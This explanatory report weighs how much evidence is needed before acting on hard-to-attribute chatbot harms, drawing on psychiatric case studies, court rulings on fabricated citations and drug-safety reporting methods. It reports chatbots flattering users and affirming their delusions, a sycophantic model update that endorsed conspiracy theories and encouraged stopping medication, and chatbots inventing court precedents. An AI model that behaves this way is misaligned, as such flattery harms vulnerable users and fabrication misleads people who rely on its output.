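# How Much Evidence to Require Before Acting on Chatbot Harms That Are Hard to Attribute

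## The decision to act before a cause is proved

People use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for work, study, advice and company. ChatGPT alone had about 900 million weekly users in early 2026, according to OpenAI. At that scale, a rare harm can affect many people and still be *diffuse*, meaning that it is spread so thinly across people or institutions that no single case shows its size. Relatives, journalists, doctors and judges report such harms one at a time, and somebody has to decide whether to act on the reports before anyone can prove what the chatbot caused.

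Proof may take years, and for some of these harms it may never come. Researchers cannot expose people to something they suspect is harmful. Instead, as Green, Freedman and Gordis explain in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (2011), written for American judges, they compare people who were exposed to it in ordinary life with people who were not. The two groups may differ in other ways that affect the outcome. Following them also takes time, and the developer may well have replaced the chatbot before the results are in.

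Waiting for proof does serious harm if chatbots are the cause, because people go on falling ill. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, then some 800 million, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) converts that to roughly 560,000 people a week, but notes that nobody outside the company has validated the estimate and that it does not separate delusions linked to the chatbot from psychosis of any other origin. The estimate is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it does not show how many people a safeguard would help.

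Acting has drawbacks too. A limit on conversation length affects every user, including the large majority who come to no harm, and closer monitoring means that people read, or programs scan, very private material. Au Yeung and colleagues also worry that alarm itself can stigmatise people with psychosis and lead others to treat unusual but harmless experiences as illness. They still want coordinated action now, but much of what they propose is cheap and reversible, such as asking patients about chatbot use, testing models before release and setting up channels for reports. These measures are easier to justify on thin evidence than taking a product away.

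### Two kinds of attribution problem

A delusion is a belief that stays fixed despite contrary evidence. *Chatbot-associated delusions* are delusions that begin or worsen during chatbot use. The press usually calls them "AI psychosis", but "chatbot-associated" leaves the cause open. The delusions themselves are often easy to see. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports sent to a support group and found descriptions of delusions in 102, most commonly a belief that the AI was conscious. Families wrote of isolation, lost jobs, broken relationships and hospital admissions.

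Joseph Pierre and colleagues, psychiatrists in the United States, published the case of a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe, over long sessions with a chatbot, that she could communicate with her dead brother. In the chat log, the chatbot encourages the belief and tells her she is not crazy. She was also short of sleep and taking a prescription stimulant. Pierre and colleagues could not establish why she became ill. The chatbot's agreement may have triggered the illness. The illness may instead have already been developing, with the chatbot supplying only its subject matter, or its early stages may have kept her typing through the night. The log is compatible with all of these explanations.

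News reports tend to attribute harm to chatbots before the cause is established. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed articles on 36 cases of psychiatric crisis. Of the 61 entries with usable data, 45 pointed to the AI system's behaviour as a cause, and one drew on police or medical records.

False citations in court filings pose a different difficulty. A chatbot asked for legal precedents will sometimes invent them, complete with case names, docket numbers and quotations. Such inventions are usually called hallucinations, and anyone with access to a law library can prove that they are false. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York ruling that made the problem famous, two lawyers had relied on ChatGPT and cited at least six decisions that do not exist. When the court asked to see the decisions,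 the lawyers produced copies, which Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records as ChatGPT's work as well.

Often nobody knows which program produced the text in a court filing. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn reviewed 114 American cases involving lawyers and found the tool named in only 34. Sometimes it is unclear whether a program produced the text at all. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025) reports the ruling in *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case in which a trial judge had signed an order that relied on two fictitious precedents. The appeal judges said that the precedents did not exist and that the husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, but they made no finding on "who (or what)" had put the precedents there.

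The total is also unknown. Charlotin's public database of such decisions held 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, according to the vendor Vaquill, but it normally includes a case only after a court has remarked on the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that the visible cases are those in which someone got caught and the court reported it.

No one adds up the damage either, and a count of bad filings is a poor measure of it because the harm varies from case to case. Opponents and courts spend hours looking for decisions that don't exist, and clients may lose their cases because their lawyers were careless. In *Shahid*, the wife had to appeal before a court threw out the order against her. But some lawyers win despite their fake citations because they were right on the merits, as Charlotin told AFP in The Star's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted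 legal briefs* (2026).

### The terms

Epidemiologists and the courts that rely on them distinguish two causal claims. *General causation* means that a product can cause a kind of harm, as smoking can cause lung cancer. *Specific causation* means that it did so in a particular case, such as one man's lung cancer. General causation is still unsettled for chatbots and delusions. It is hardly disputed for false citations, since anyone can watch a chatbot invent a court case, and the doubt is about which tool and which person produced a given error.

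*Exposure* is the amount of use during which the harm could occur, counted in people, conversations or time. Someone who talks to a chatbot until four every morning has far more exposure than someone who asks for a recipe once a week, though each counts as one user. The *background rate* is how often the harm would occur without the product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 in 100,000 adults would have a first episode of psychosis in a given year if chatbots did not exist. Among 100 million users, about 30,000 would then have one anyway, and many of them would have been using a chatbot at the time.

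*Relative risk* is the rate of harm among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed. If 45 per 100,000 heavy users fell ill, compared with the background rate of 30, their relative risk would be 1.5. For comparison, Green and colleagues cite early studies by Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in which people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers.

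The invented numbers also show why a single case can stay unresolved after the general question is closed. If heavy users resemble everyone else in all other respects, which is a generous assumption, then 30 of every 45 heavy users who fall ill would have done so regardless and 15 would not. Examining one patient may give no hint of which group she belongs to. Green and colleagues consider that individual question beyond the limits of epidemiology. Courts still answer it, by reasoning from probabilities, because they have to decide the plaintiff's case.

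A *signal* is information that suggests a new or changed link between a product and a harm, strong enough to justify investigation but not proof of cause. It may appear long before anyone has calculated a relative risk. A run of similar reports soon after a chatbot update would be a signal. Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary signal detection and decline to use them to estimate prevalence or draw conclusions about cause.

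Anyone who decides whether to act on signals will make two kinds of mistake. A *false alarm* is a response to a link that does not exist, as when a regulator restricts a chatbot because of a rise in reports that came entirely from a rise in users. A *missed harm* is a real link that gets no response, as when a developer waits three years for a study to confirm a harm that the first fifty families had already reported. Acting on weaker signals means more false alarms and fewer missed harms. The right balance depends on the action, because a false alarm that leads to an extra question in a clinic does far less harm than one that leads to the withdrawal of a product. Setting an *action threshold* for each action makes this explicit. The threshold is the probability of causation above which taking the action is better than not taking it.

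### Who decides

Four kinds of decision-maker receive these reports, and each sees a different part of the problem. According to Au Yeung and colleagues, who describe three of them, clinicians see the patients but cannot see inside the model, developers have the conversations but lack the clinical training to interpret them, and regulators have enforcement powers but no signal to act on.

The developer can move fastest. It can rewrite the instructions the model receives before each conversation, add software that detects a conversation going wrong, cap the length of sessions, or retrain the model to flatter less. It can do all of this without anyone's permission and without anyone outside knowing. A clinician acts on one patient at a time. She can ask about chatbot use as routinely as about drugs and alcohol, read the transcripts if the patient agrees, and suggest cutting down. These steps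 do little harm if she is wrong to suspect the chatbot.

Au Yeung and colleagues would like regulators to require disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Some officials have already acted without waiting for proof of causation. In December 2025 the US National Association of Attorneys General wrote to the leading AI companies, calling "sycophantic and delusional" outputs a danger to the public and insisting on further safeguards. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user.) This approach treats the matter as one of consumer protection, where what the product does matters more than a diagnosis of any one user.

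When a lawyer files invented precedents, the judge can punish the lawyer without finding out which program wrote them. The judge in *Mata* found nothing wrong in itself with using a reliable AI tool and relied on lawyers' existing duty to check what they file. The Georgia judges in *Shahid* imposed a $2,500 penalty, the most the law allowed, though they only speculated that AI had written the brief. The Star reports heavier penalties in a Mississippi case from June 2026, in which lawyers on both sides had cited non-existent cases. The judge fined four of them a total of $8,000 and barred two from her district's court for two years.

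Courts hold the person who signs a filing responsible for it, so they can ignore much of the attribution problem. The problem still matters to anyone who wants to know whether one legal research tool is worse than another. It applies fully when a family asks a court to make a chatbot company pay for a psychosis, because the dispute is then about whether the product caused the injury.

### The example of medicines, and where it fails

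The practice of acting on reports before proof is best developed in drug safety, where it grew out of the thalidomide disaster. Companies sold thalidomide, a sedative, in many countries from the late 1950s, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Thousands gave birth to children with malformed limbs. Doctors who had noticed the pattern among their patients raised the alarm in 1961, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in West Germany before formal epidemiological studies had confirmed the link. Governments then built permanent systems to collect such warnings, including Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which began taking reports of suspected side effects in 1964. Monitoring medicines after they go on sale to find harms that trials missed is called *pharmacovigilance*. Alexandre Hudon, one of the psychiatrists who reviewed the news coverage, suggests in Open Forum's *AI chatbots and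 mental health* that AI and mental health may be on a similar path.

The parallel has considerable merit because chatbots, like medicines, reach millions of people after tests that cannot catch every rare harm. Au Yeung and colleagues propose adapting the Yellow Card scheme to take reports about chatbots. But thalidomide's harm was easier to detect, because the malformations were otherwise so rare that a handful in one clinic stood out. Psychosis has a substantial background rate, so we should expect a handful of cases among chatbot users even if chatbots caused none of them.

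Unlike a tablet of a given strength, a chatbot can also change from month to month. In April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, had made it excessively sycophantic, and in the same month the company introduced memory that carried over between chats. Of the reports Morrin and colleagues analysed that give a start date for the harm, most give one in the second or third quarter of 2025. That could reflect the changes, or merely growth in use. A report that names only "ChatGPT" may therefore refer to any of several products, and the person who wrote it may have had no way of knowing which.

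Dose is also difficult to measure. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025) explains that the dose of a toxic substance includes both the magnitude and the duration of exposure. Hours of chatbot use measure duration well enough, but two people who spend the same hours may receive entirely different text, as when a chatbot helps one person with a spreadsheet and confirms another's belief that he is a prophet. Chatbot users also have no prescriber who would ask about a history of psychosis beforehand or notice a change at the next appointment.

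Chat logs could make chatbots easier to study than medicines, because a transcript records the exposure word for word, which no blood test can do. But developers hold the logs, and outside researchers see very little of them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) had to rely on cases solicited from users through channels with limited reach. The paper asks companies to share anonymised records with independent researchers and health authorities, including borderline conversations that led to no reported harm. Without those conversations, a researcher who finds flattery in the logs of people who fell ill cannot tell whether it was any less common in the logs of people who stayed well.

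### The order of the work

Someone who has to decide under these conditions first writes down what counts as a case and collects reports under that rule. They then look for a signal in the reports and compare the cases with the amount of use and the background rate. Many alarming totals shrink or become impossible to interpret at this step. Next they judge causation, which is harder for delusions, and set a threshold for each available action. Drug regulators have decades of experience acting at this point, before proof, and their decisions can guide the triggers that legislators and companies write down in advance. False citations need a variant of this sequence because only the scale of the error is uncertain. A claim for damages comes last because it requires a finding about one particular person.

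## Defining a case and collecting reports

Psychiatrists have no agreed rule for what counts as a chatbot-associated delusion. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, treats "AI-associated psychosis" as a descriptive term, not an established diagnosis. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, told the Harvard Gazette in *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that press coverage had led him to expect a wave of patients, but it never came. He also complained that people now apply the label whenever AI plays any part, which makes it hard to identify anyone whom a chatbot really did make ill.

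Torous and the journalists may both be right, because they may be counting different things. A *case definition* is a written rule for deciding which events qualify as cases, and with what certainty. Researchers in Denmark and Tennessee each needed such a rule to search patient records, and their results show how much the count depends on it.

### Two searches of patient records

*Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* (Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, 2026) describes a search of a Danish regional psychiatric service's notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings, which the researchers got by asking ChatGPT how people mistype its name. According to *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026), the service covers about 1.4 million residents, and the search included nearly 54,000 patients and more than ten million notes written between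 September 2022 and June 2025.

The search returned 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. They judged that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 patients. The most common was worsened delusions, in 11 patients. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or questions about methods of self-injury, five involved calorie counting by people with eating disorders, and a few involved mania or compulsive use. The researchers also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for instance to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely, and 20 who had used them for practical tasks.

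A journalist could truthfully report any of three numbers from this study: 126 patients whose notes mentioned a chatbot, 38 with some potential harm, and 11 with worsened delusions. The last two are about 70 and 20 per 100,000 patients in the service. A headline would probably use the 38, but someone deciding what to do about delusions needs the 11.

In *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, Bergson and colleagues (2026) searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee from December 2022 to April 2026. They used broader search terms than the Danish study, including plain "AI" as well as "ChatGPT", but kept only patients whose primary diagnosis included psychosis. That rule would have excluded many of the Danish patients with other kinds of harm. Three raters read the notes of the remaining 73 patients and classed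 28 as having "AI psychosis". Another 17 had used AI in a neutral way, and 28 had delusions about AI but no record in their notes of ever talking to a chatbot.

Those delusions about AI are easily miscounted as cases. People with psychosis have long had delusions about the technology of their day, and Torous gives radio and television as examples. A careless search would count someone who believes an AI is watching him through the walls, even if he has never used a chatbot and so has had no exposure. Counting such people would have doubled the Vanderbilt total.

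The raters also sorted the 28 patients with "AI psychosis" by the chatbot's role in the illness, using four categories that Torous and two co-authors set out in *The Lancet*. A *catalyst* triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of psychotic illness. An *amplifier* makes existing symptoms worse. A *co-author* helps to develop a story that leads the user towards risky acts. Torous's example is the British teenager who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot had encouraged his belief that he was an assassin. The chatbot is an *object* when the delusion is about the chatbot itself, as when a user decides that it is conscious or divine.

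Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that the raters put 64% of the 28 patients in the amplifier category and 21% in the object category, and that they rarely chose catalyst. If each patient had one role, those percentages amount to 18 amplifiers, 6 objects and 4 others. The same set of records then supports very different totals:

| Rule applied to the Vanderbilt records | Patients |
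|---|---|
| Psychosis, with any relevant mention of AI in the notes | 73 |
| Psychosis linked to chatbot use, or delusions about AI without it | 56 |
| Psychosis linked to chatbot use | 28 |
| Psychosis linked to chatbot use, except where the chatbot was only the object | 22 |
| Psychosis with the chatbot as catalyst or co-author | 4 |

There is a good argument for leaving out cases in which the chatbot is the object of a delusion. Torous describes a person who is developing schizophrenia and comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. He says the schizophrenia would probably develop without the chatbot. But a rater has to infer this from a few lines in a medical record, and a chatbot that agrees it is divine may be both the object of a delusion and an amplifier of it.

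The finding that chatbots were rarely catalysts also depends on how the raters distinguished catalysts from amplifiers. Torous reserves "amplifier" for patients with a documented history of psychosis or delusions. At Vanderbilt, 17 of the 28 patients with "AI psychosis" (61%) were in their first psychotic episode. The raters classified 18 of the 28 as amplifier cases, so at least 7 patients must have been in both groups. The raters presumably saw early symptoms in notes from before the chatbot use. That approach is reasonable, but a team that required a documented history could have classified some of those patients as catalyst cases. According to Psychiatric News, nobody has clinically validated the rating system.

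The 28 patients amount to 13 per 100,000 of the 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt in the period. The similarity to the Danish figure of 20 per 100,000 for worsened delusions may be a coincidence. The search word "ChatGPT" matched for only about 15 of the 28, so the narrower Danish search could have missed many similar patients. The Danish service also doesn't routinely ask patients about chatbots, so Østergaard's team could find only patients who brought the subject up and whose doctor or nurse wrote it down.

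### A graded definition

Torous would like clinicians to ask whether the AI was the catalyst instead of whether a patient has AI psychosis. That may well be the better question for treating one patient, but it would fail as a rule for collecting cases because, as Torous says, the catalyst role is very hard to prove. A register limited to proven cases would stay almost empty, and nobody could use it to find out whether AI can be a catalyst.

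Vaccine researchers had a similar difficulty and separated the event from its cause. The Brighton Collaboration, an international network that writes case definitions for illnesses after vaccination, grades how well the evidence documents the illness, whether or not the vaccine had anything to do with it. A definition of chatbot-associated delusions on the same principle could have three grades:

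- A *possible* case needs a first-hand account, from the user, a relative or a clinician, of a delusion that began or grew worse during a period of chatbot use. The account has to describe the belief and give a rough date for the change.
- A *probable* case also needs a clinician who has examined the person and recorded a delusion, and notes that place the chatbot use before the delusion began or worsened.
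- A *confirmed* case needs, in addition, dated chat logs in which the belief appears and develops, and some independent record of the person's mental state beforehand.

Delusions about AI in someone who has not used a chatbot do not qualify at any grade. Suicidal thoughts and eating disorders without a delusion do not qualify either, but they are serious enough to deserve their own definitions. The person recording a case separately notes the chatbot's apparent role and anything else that might explain the delusion, such as lack of sleep, drugs or earlier illness. None of these affects the grade.

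The case of a young woman who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother is a good test of the definition, and it reaches the top grade. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes her illness as new-onset psychosis in the setting of chatbot use. Psychiatrists examined her, which makes the case at least probable. Her chat logs also survive, and *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* (López González) quotes the chatbot assuring her that she was "at the edge of something". Her earlier condition is documented too. *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion* (Dolan, 2025) lists depression, anxiety and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, treated with antidepressants and stimulants, but no earlier psychosis.

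The grade "confirmed" means only that a psychosis demonstrably developed during chatbot use, not that we know what caused it. The patient's history makes the chatbot a possible catalyst, but other explanations remain open, so the entry under "role" has to be "undetermined". The logs contain only what she typed, so they cannot rule out that the belief had begun to form before she mentioned it.

A second published case shows why the grade should not depend on cause. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors did not consider the chatbot the primary cause of the patient's illness, but they thought it was one of several factors that affected the patient's behaviour, engagement with treatment and mental state. A register of suspected catalysts would leave this patient out. Under the graded definition, the case would count as probable if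 the notes showed that the chatbot use came before the deterioration. The substance use would be recorded too, so that reviewers could see if many similar cases also involved drugs.

Requiring chat logs will make confirmed cases few and unrepresentative. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it. Those who do hand over their logs may be unusual, for instance because the family is preparing a lawsuit. Confirmed cases are still the right ones to study in detail, and Østergaard wants clinicians to publish more of them with their patients' consent, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. Possible and probable cases are more useful for counting, as long as the published count lists each grade separately.

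### How drug and vaccine reporting works

Searches of hospital records are slow and miss everyone who never saw a doctor. Drug regulators rely heavily on *spontaneous reports*, which are accounts of suspected harm that someone chose to send in. In the United States, doctors, pharmacists, patients and relatives can all report a suspected drug reaction to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or to the manufacturer, which has to pass the report on. Most of the agency's drug reports come through manufacturers. The reports go into a database long known as FAERS, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System. The FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention run a separate system for vaccines, VAERS. In Britain, the Yellow Card scheme covers both medicines and vaccines. It first took reports only from doctors and dentists, but now also takes them from other health workers and the public.

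All of these systems collect reports of suspected harm, because a doctor who waited until she was sure would usually report too late or never. By international convention, a valid drug report needs only four things: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected product and a suspected reaction. A person can be identifiable without being named, since initials or an age can be enough to show that the person exists and to recognise them in another report.

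An assessor can count a report with only those four elements but can do little else with it. To judge it, she needs the dose, the dates the patient started and stopped the drug, and any other medicines and earlier illnesses. It helps greatly to know whether the reaction faded when the patient stopped the drug and came back when he took it again. Most of this carries over to chatbots. The doctors who described the substance-induced psychosis suggest asking patients which models they use, what they use them for, how often, and how this affects their work and relationships. A reporting form could add the dates, the longest session, the hours of sleep and what happened when the person stopped. The developer would have to fill in the model's version.

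One event can produce several reports. A patient reports her reaction, her doctor reports it too, and the manufacturer forwards a third report from her pharmacist. Regulators use software to suggest reports that are likely to match, based on age, sex, dates, product and reaction. Staff check the doubtful matches, and matching reports are linked into a single case. Matching too loosely can merge two patients into one case, while matching too strictly can count the same patient twice. Follow-up information keeps the original case number so that it isn't counted as a new case.

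Duplicates could be a worse problem with chatbots, because the reports go to organizations that do not check them against each other's. A family might write to a support group, complain to the developer, speak to two newspapers and then sue. Adding up the support group's letters, the press stories and the lawsuits would count one illness four or five times.

### Missing reports and sudden floods of them

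Most drug reactions never reach a regulator. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared spontaneous reports with the reactions found by more thorough methods. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

Nobody should use that median to correct a count of chatbot reports, because the range is too wide. If 100 true cases had been reported, under-reporting of 82% would imply about 560 cases in all, and under-reporting of 98% would imply 5,000. The studies also concerned medicines, which have established reporting channels that doctors know about, and nobody has measured the under-reporting rate for chatbots. The correction also assumes that every report describes a real effect of the product, which is the point in dispute. The review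 does establish that a small number of reports is poor evidence that the harm is small.

Reports can also increase when the harm does not. *Stimulated reporting* is a rise in reports that follows publicity, a warning or a lawsuit. Some people connect their illness with the product for the first time, and others who had already made the connection learn where to report it. New Zealand had an extreme case after 2007, when a manufacturer changed the formulation of a common thyroid tablet but kept the active ingredient. Kate Faasse and colleagues found in a 2009 *BMJ* paper that there had been 14 reports of side effects in the previous thirty years and more than 1,400 in the eighteen months after the change, during which the press and television covered the story. Some of those patients may have had real trouble with the new tablets, but the rise in reports is weak evidence of how many did.

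Hospital records are subject to the same effect, because staff record what they have learned to notice. The Danish team found a clear increase over time in notes that mentioned potentially harmful chatbot use. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater staff awareness, which he welcomes because he believes most cases still go unrecorded. He may be right on both points, in which case the trend in the notes cannot show whether the harm itself is growing.

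The timing of the Vanderbilt cases needs the same caution. Twenty-four of the 28 patients presented after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers point to that model's documented sycophancy. The months after the release make up a little over half of the study period and contain 86% of the cases. But by then more people were using chatbots, and more clinicians had heard of "AI psychosis". The study began because clinicians at Vanderbilt had noticed more patients with AI-related delusions, and clinicians who have noticed a pattern tend to ask about it and record the answers.

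Investigators can partly correct for the effect of publicity by dating each case from when the symptoms began rather than when the report arrived. If a television programme merely reminded people of old illnesses, the burst of reports that follows it will then spread back over the preceding years. Investigators can also ask people what prompted them to report. Neither step helps much if a news story has already changed how people remember what happened, so it is better to have the reporting form in use before the publicity starts.

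### News stories and incident databases

News reports cover a more selective sample of cases than hospitals see. Chung and colleagues searched Google News for reports of psychiatric crises linked to chatbots, screened the first 100 results of each query and kept 71 articles on 36 cases, published between September 2025 and January 2026. Of the 61 articles that the reviewers could code for outcome, 35 described a suicide and only 12 a psychiatric hospital admission. Of the 45 that they could code for legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. A lawsuit gives a journalist a named plaintiff, a story and documents, none of which are available when someone is deluded for a month and recovers at home.

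These figures also show the problem with duplicates. The review's abstract gives a coded severity for 61 "cases", but there were only 36 cases, so the unit must be the article. A suicide that six newspapers covered counts six times. The share of suicides among the articles therefore measures coverage, and the share among the 36 people could be much lower.

Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of the 61 articles, family testimony in 8, lawsuits or complaints in 7, and police or medical records in almost none. More than half of the articles gave no information about the person's psychiatric history, and only 4 of the 71 mentioned an alternative explanation. Chat logs are excellent evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but they cannot replace an examination of the person, and a newspaper prints only a few lines from what may be thousands of messages, usually lines chosen by a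 relative or a lawyer. Under the graded definition, most of the stories about delusions would count as possible cases. Some would become probable or confirmed if an investigator obtained the hospital notes, so it makes sense to use press reports to find people to approach.

Two public databases collect AI incidents more systematically, though both depend largely on the same press. Anyone can submit an event to the non-profit AI Incident Database, and its editors accept events that involve an alleged harm or near-harm in which an AI system is implicated. They file all reports of one event under one number, which prevents most double counting. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), instead uses software to gather news about AI from around the world. It also includes hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led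 to harm.

Their biases differ. The AI Incident Database reflects what its contributors notice and care about and how much time its editors have. One volunteer with an interest in chatbots could raise its count of chatbot incidents even if no more were occurring. The OECD monitor depends less on individual enthusiasm, but its totals rise whenever newspapers write more about AI, and software that sorts thousands of articles will misfile some of them. Neither source will include patients whose illnesses were never in the news.

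*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection to using such collections to judge a product. The entries can concern any AI system, and often concern how someone used it. In one of the paper's examples, police in New Orleans used facial recognition despite a ban, and the harm came from their conduct rather than a software failure. Adding up such entries gives a rough frequency of news events by type and severity, but it does not show whether one version of a chatbot flatters deluded users more than the previous version. That comparison requires many comparable reports about the same product.

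### Proposals for user reporting

Dai and colleagues propose *aggregated individual reporting*, in which people who use or are affected by a particular AI system report their bad experiences with it. An administrator combines the reports over time to describe how the system behaves, and decides in advance which patterns will lead to which actions. Their existing example from vaccine safety is VAERS, where an unusually high number of reports of one reaction leads to further investigation (the next section covers the statistics). They know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

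Dai and colleagues' main evidence that ordinary users notice things a developer's tests miss is the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. Users complained online that ChatGPT was endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. No formal reporting system was involved. But as Dai and colleagues point out, the problem was well suited to social media because it seemed to affect everyone and made for funny or alarming screenshots. Complaints about a fault that harms a few isolated people over several months do not spread that way. Someone who believes his chatbot has chosen him as a prophet is unlikely to post a complaint about it. His sister might, but she has no obvious place to send one.

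Some faults also become visible only when somebody reads many reports together. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital that collects its staff's comments on an AI tool for writing up consultations. A doctor who corrects one wrong prescription thinks little of it, but the hospital might learn from fifty such corrections that the tool makes mistakes whenever a patient has to take medicine on a schedule. It can then warn its doctors and inform the company. Bug bounties, which reward people for finding faults, usually deal with problems one at a time and would tend to miss such a pattern.

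Two other proposals concern who should receive the reports. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which academics wrote at the governor's request, recommends combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. These would complement each other, since developers can see faults that no user would recognise and relatives can see a breakdown that leaves no trace on the company's servers. Au Yeung and colleagues propose adapting the Yellow Card scheme, which British doctors already know. If the medicines regulator ran the adapted scheme, trained assessors would be available from the first day. But most general-purpose chatbots fall outside that regulator's powers, so it could do little about the reports it collected.

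Dai and colleagues leave open whether the developer, an organisation that uses the product or an outside body should be in charge. A developer can check a complaint against the actual conversation and the exact model version within minutes. But it has a commercial reason to find nothing, and if it recorded no cases, outsiders could not tell whether no harm had occurred or complaints had been ignored. A health authority would be more credible and could compare companies, but it would start without the conversation logs. It seems preferable for an outside body to receive the reports and for the developer to preserve the relevant conversations and supply technical details on request.

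Privacy is the most serious objection to any of these schemes. A useful report of a delusion may contain months of intimate conversation, including other people's secrets, whereas a report of a drug reaction can omit almost everything about the patient's inner life. The reporter will often be a relative, and the patient may object or be too ill to consent. If the delusion is about surveillance, it could get worse when the patient learns that someone has sent the chats to an authority. A scheme can reduce the danger by first taking a short form with no transcript, then asking for the logs once the patient has recovered enough to decide. Many patients will refuse, and their cases will then stay at the possible or probable grade, which is an acceptable loss.

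Drug databases already contain mistaken and malicious reports, and a single false report does little damage when the administrator acts only on a pattern. A coordinated campaign is more dangerous, because an angry online community or a competitor could use a chatbot to write a thousand plausible family tragedies in an afternoon. Requiring reporters to give contact details, as drug regulators do, would stop the crudest attempts. Staff could also telephone a random sample of reporters before treating a sudden rise as real. Requiring proof of identity from everyone would be safer still, but it would scare off some of the families whose reports are most needed.

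The cost depends on how many people send reports and how closely someone reads them. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users sent a report each year, there would be 90,000 reports. At half an hour each, reading them would take 45,000 hours, or about 25 people working full time. A large developer could pay for that easily and a health ministry could manage it, but a volunteer database could not. Following up the serious cases would cost more, because someone has to obtain medical notes, read long transcripts and speak to the family. A scheme with little money would do better to start with psychiatric clinics, where a clinician has already examined the patient and a report can begin as a probable case. It would miss people who never seek treatment, so it would later need a public form to reach them.

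## Finding a signal in the reports

Someone who receives tens of thousands of reports a year cannot rely on noticing a pattern while reading them. Drug regulators use *disproportionality analysis*, which checks whether a harm makes up a larger share of the reports about one product than of the reports about the others. Counting how many reports each chatbot has of users' delusions doesn't help much, because the chatbot with the most users will probably have the most reports of every harm.

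### Comparing shares of reports

Suppose that a health authority keeps a register of complaints about chatbots, with these invented numbers:

| | Delusions | Other complaints | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 12 | 188 | 200 |
| All other chatbots | 30 | 2,370 | 2,400 |

Delusions make up 6% of the reports about A and 1.25% of the reports about the others. The *proportional reporting ratio* is A's share divided by the others' share, which is 4.8. The *reporting odds ratio* divides the odds instead. A has 12 reports of delusions to 188 of anything else, and the others have 30 to 2,370, so the ratio is about 5.0. The two measures are close when the harm is a small part of all reports.

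Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed the proportional reporting ratio on Britain's Yellow Card data. They counted a result as a signal if the ratio was at least 2, chi-squared was at least 4 and there were at least three cases. Chi-squared measures how far the counts in the table are from what we would expect if delusions made up the same share of reports for every chatbot. A would then have about 3.2 reports of delusions. It actually has 12, and chi-squared is about 26, so A meets the rule easily. Chance alone produces a value of 4 or more less than one time in twenty. Analysts still use these three conditions, sometimes with a correction for testing many drugs and reactions at once, as in *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*.

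A ratio of 4.8 does not mean that A's users are 4.8 times as likely to become deluded, because the register omits people who use A and never complain. The ratio also depends on complaints unrelated to delusions. If A's developer fixed a billing fault and 100 of those complaints disappeared, delusions would make up 12 of the remaining 100 reports and the ratio would double to 9.6.

When Evans and colleagues applied their rule to 15 recently marketed drugs, it produced 481 signals in three years. Of these, 70% were known side effects, which is good evidence that the method finds real ones. Another 13% were probably due to the disease being treated, and 17%, or about 80 signals, needed further evaluation. Signals about chatbots could also come from users' existing problems. If A is a companion app that appeals to people who are already isolated or unwell, delusions may be prominent among its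 reports even if it has no effect on anyone's mind.

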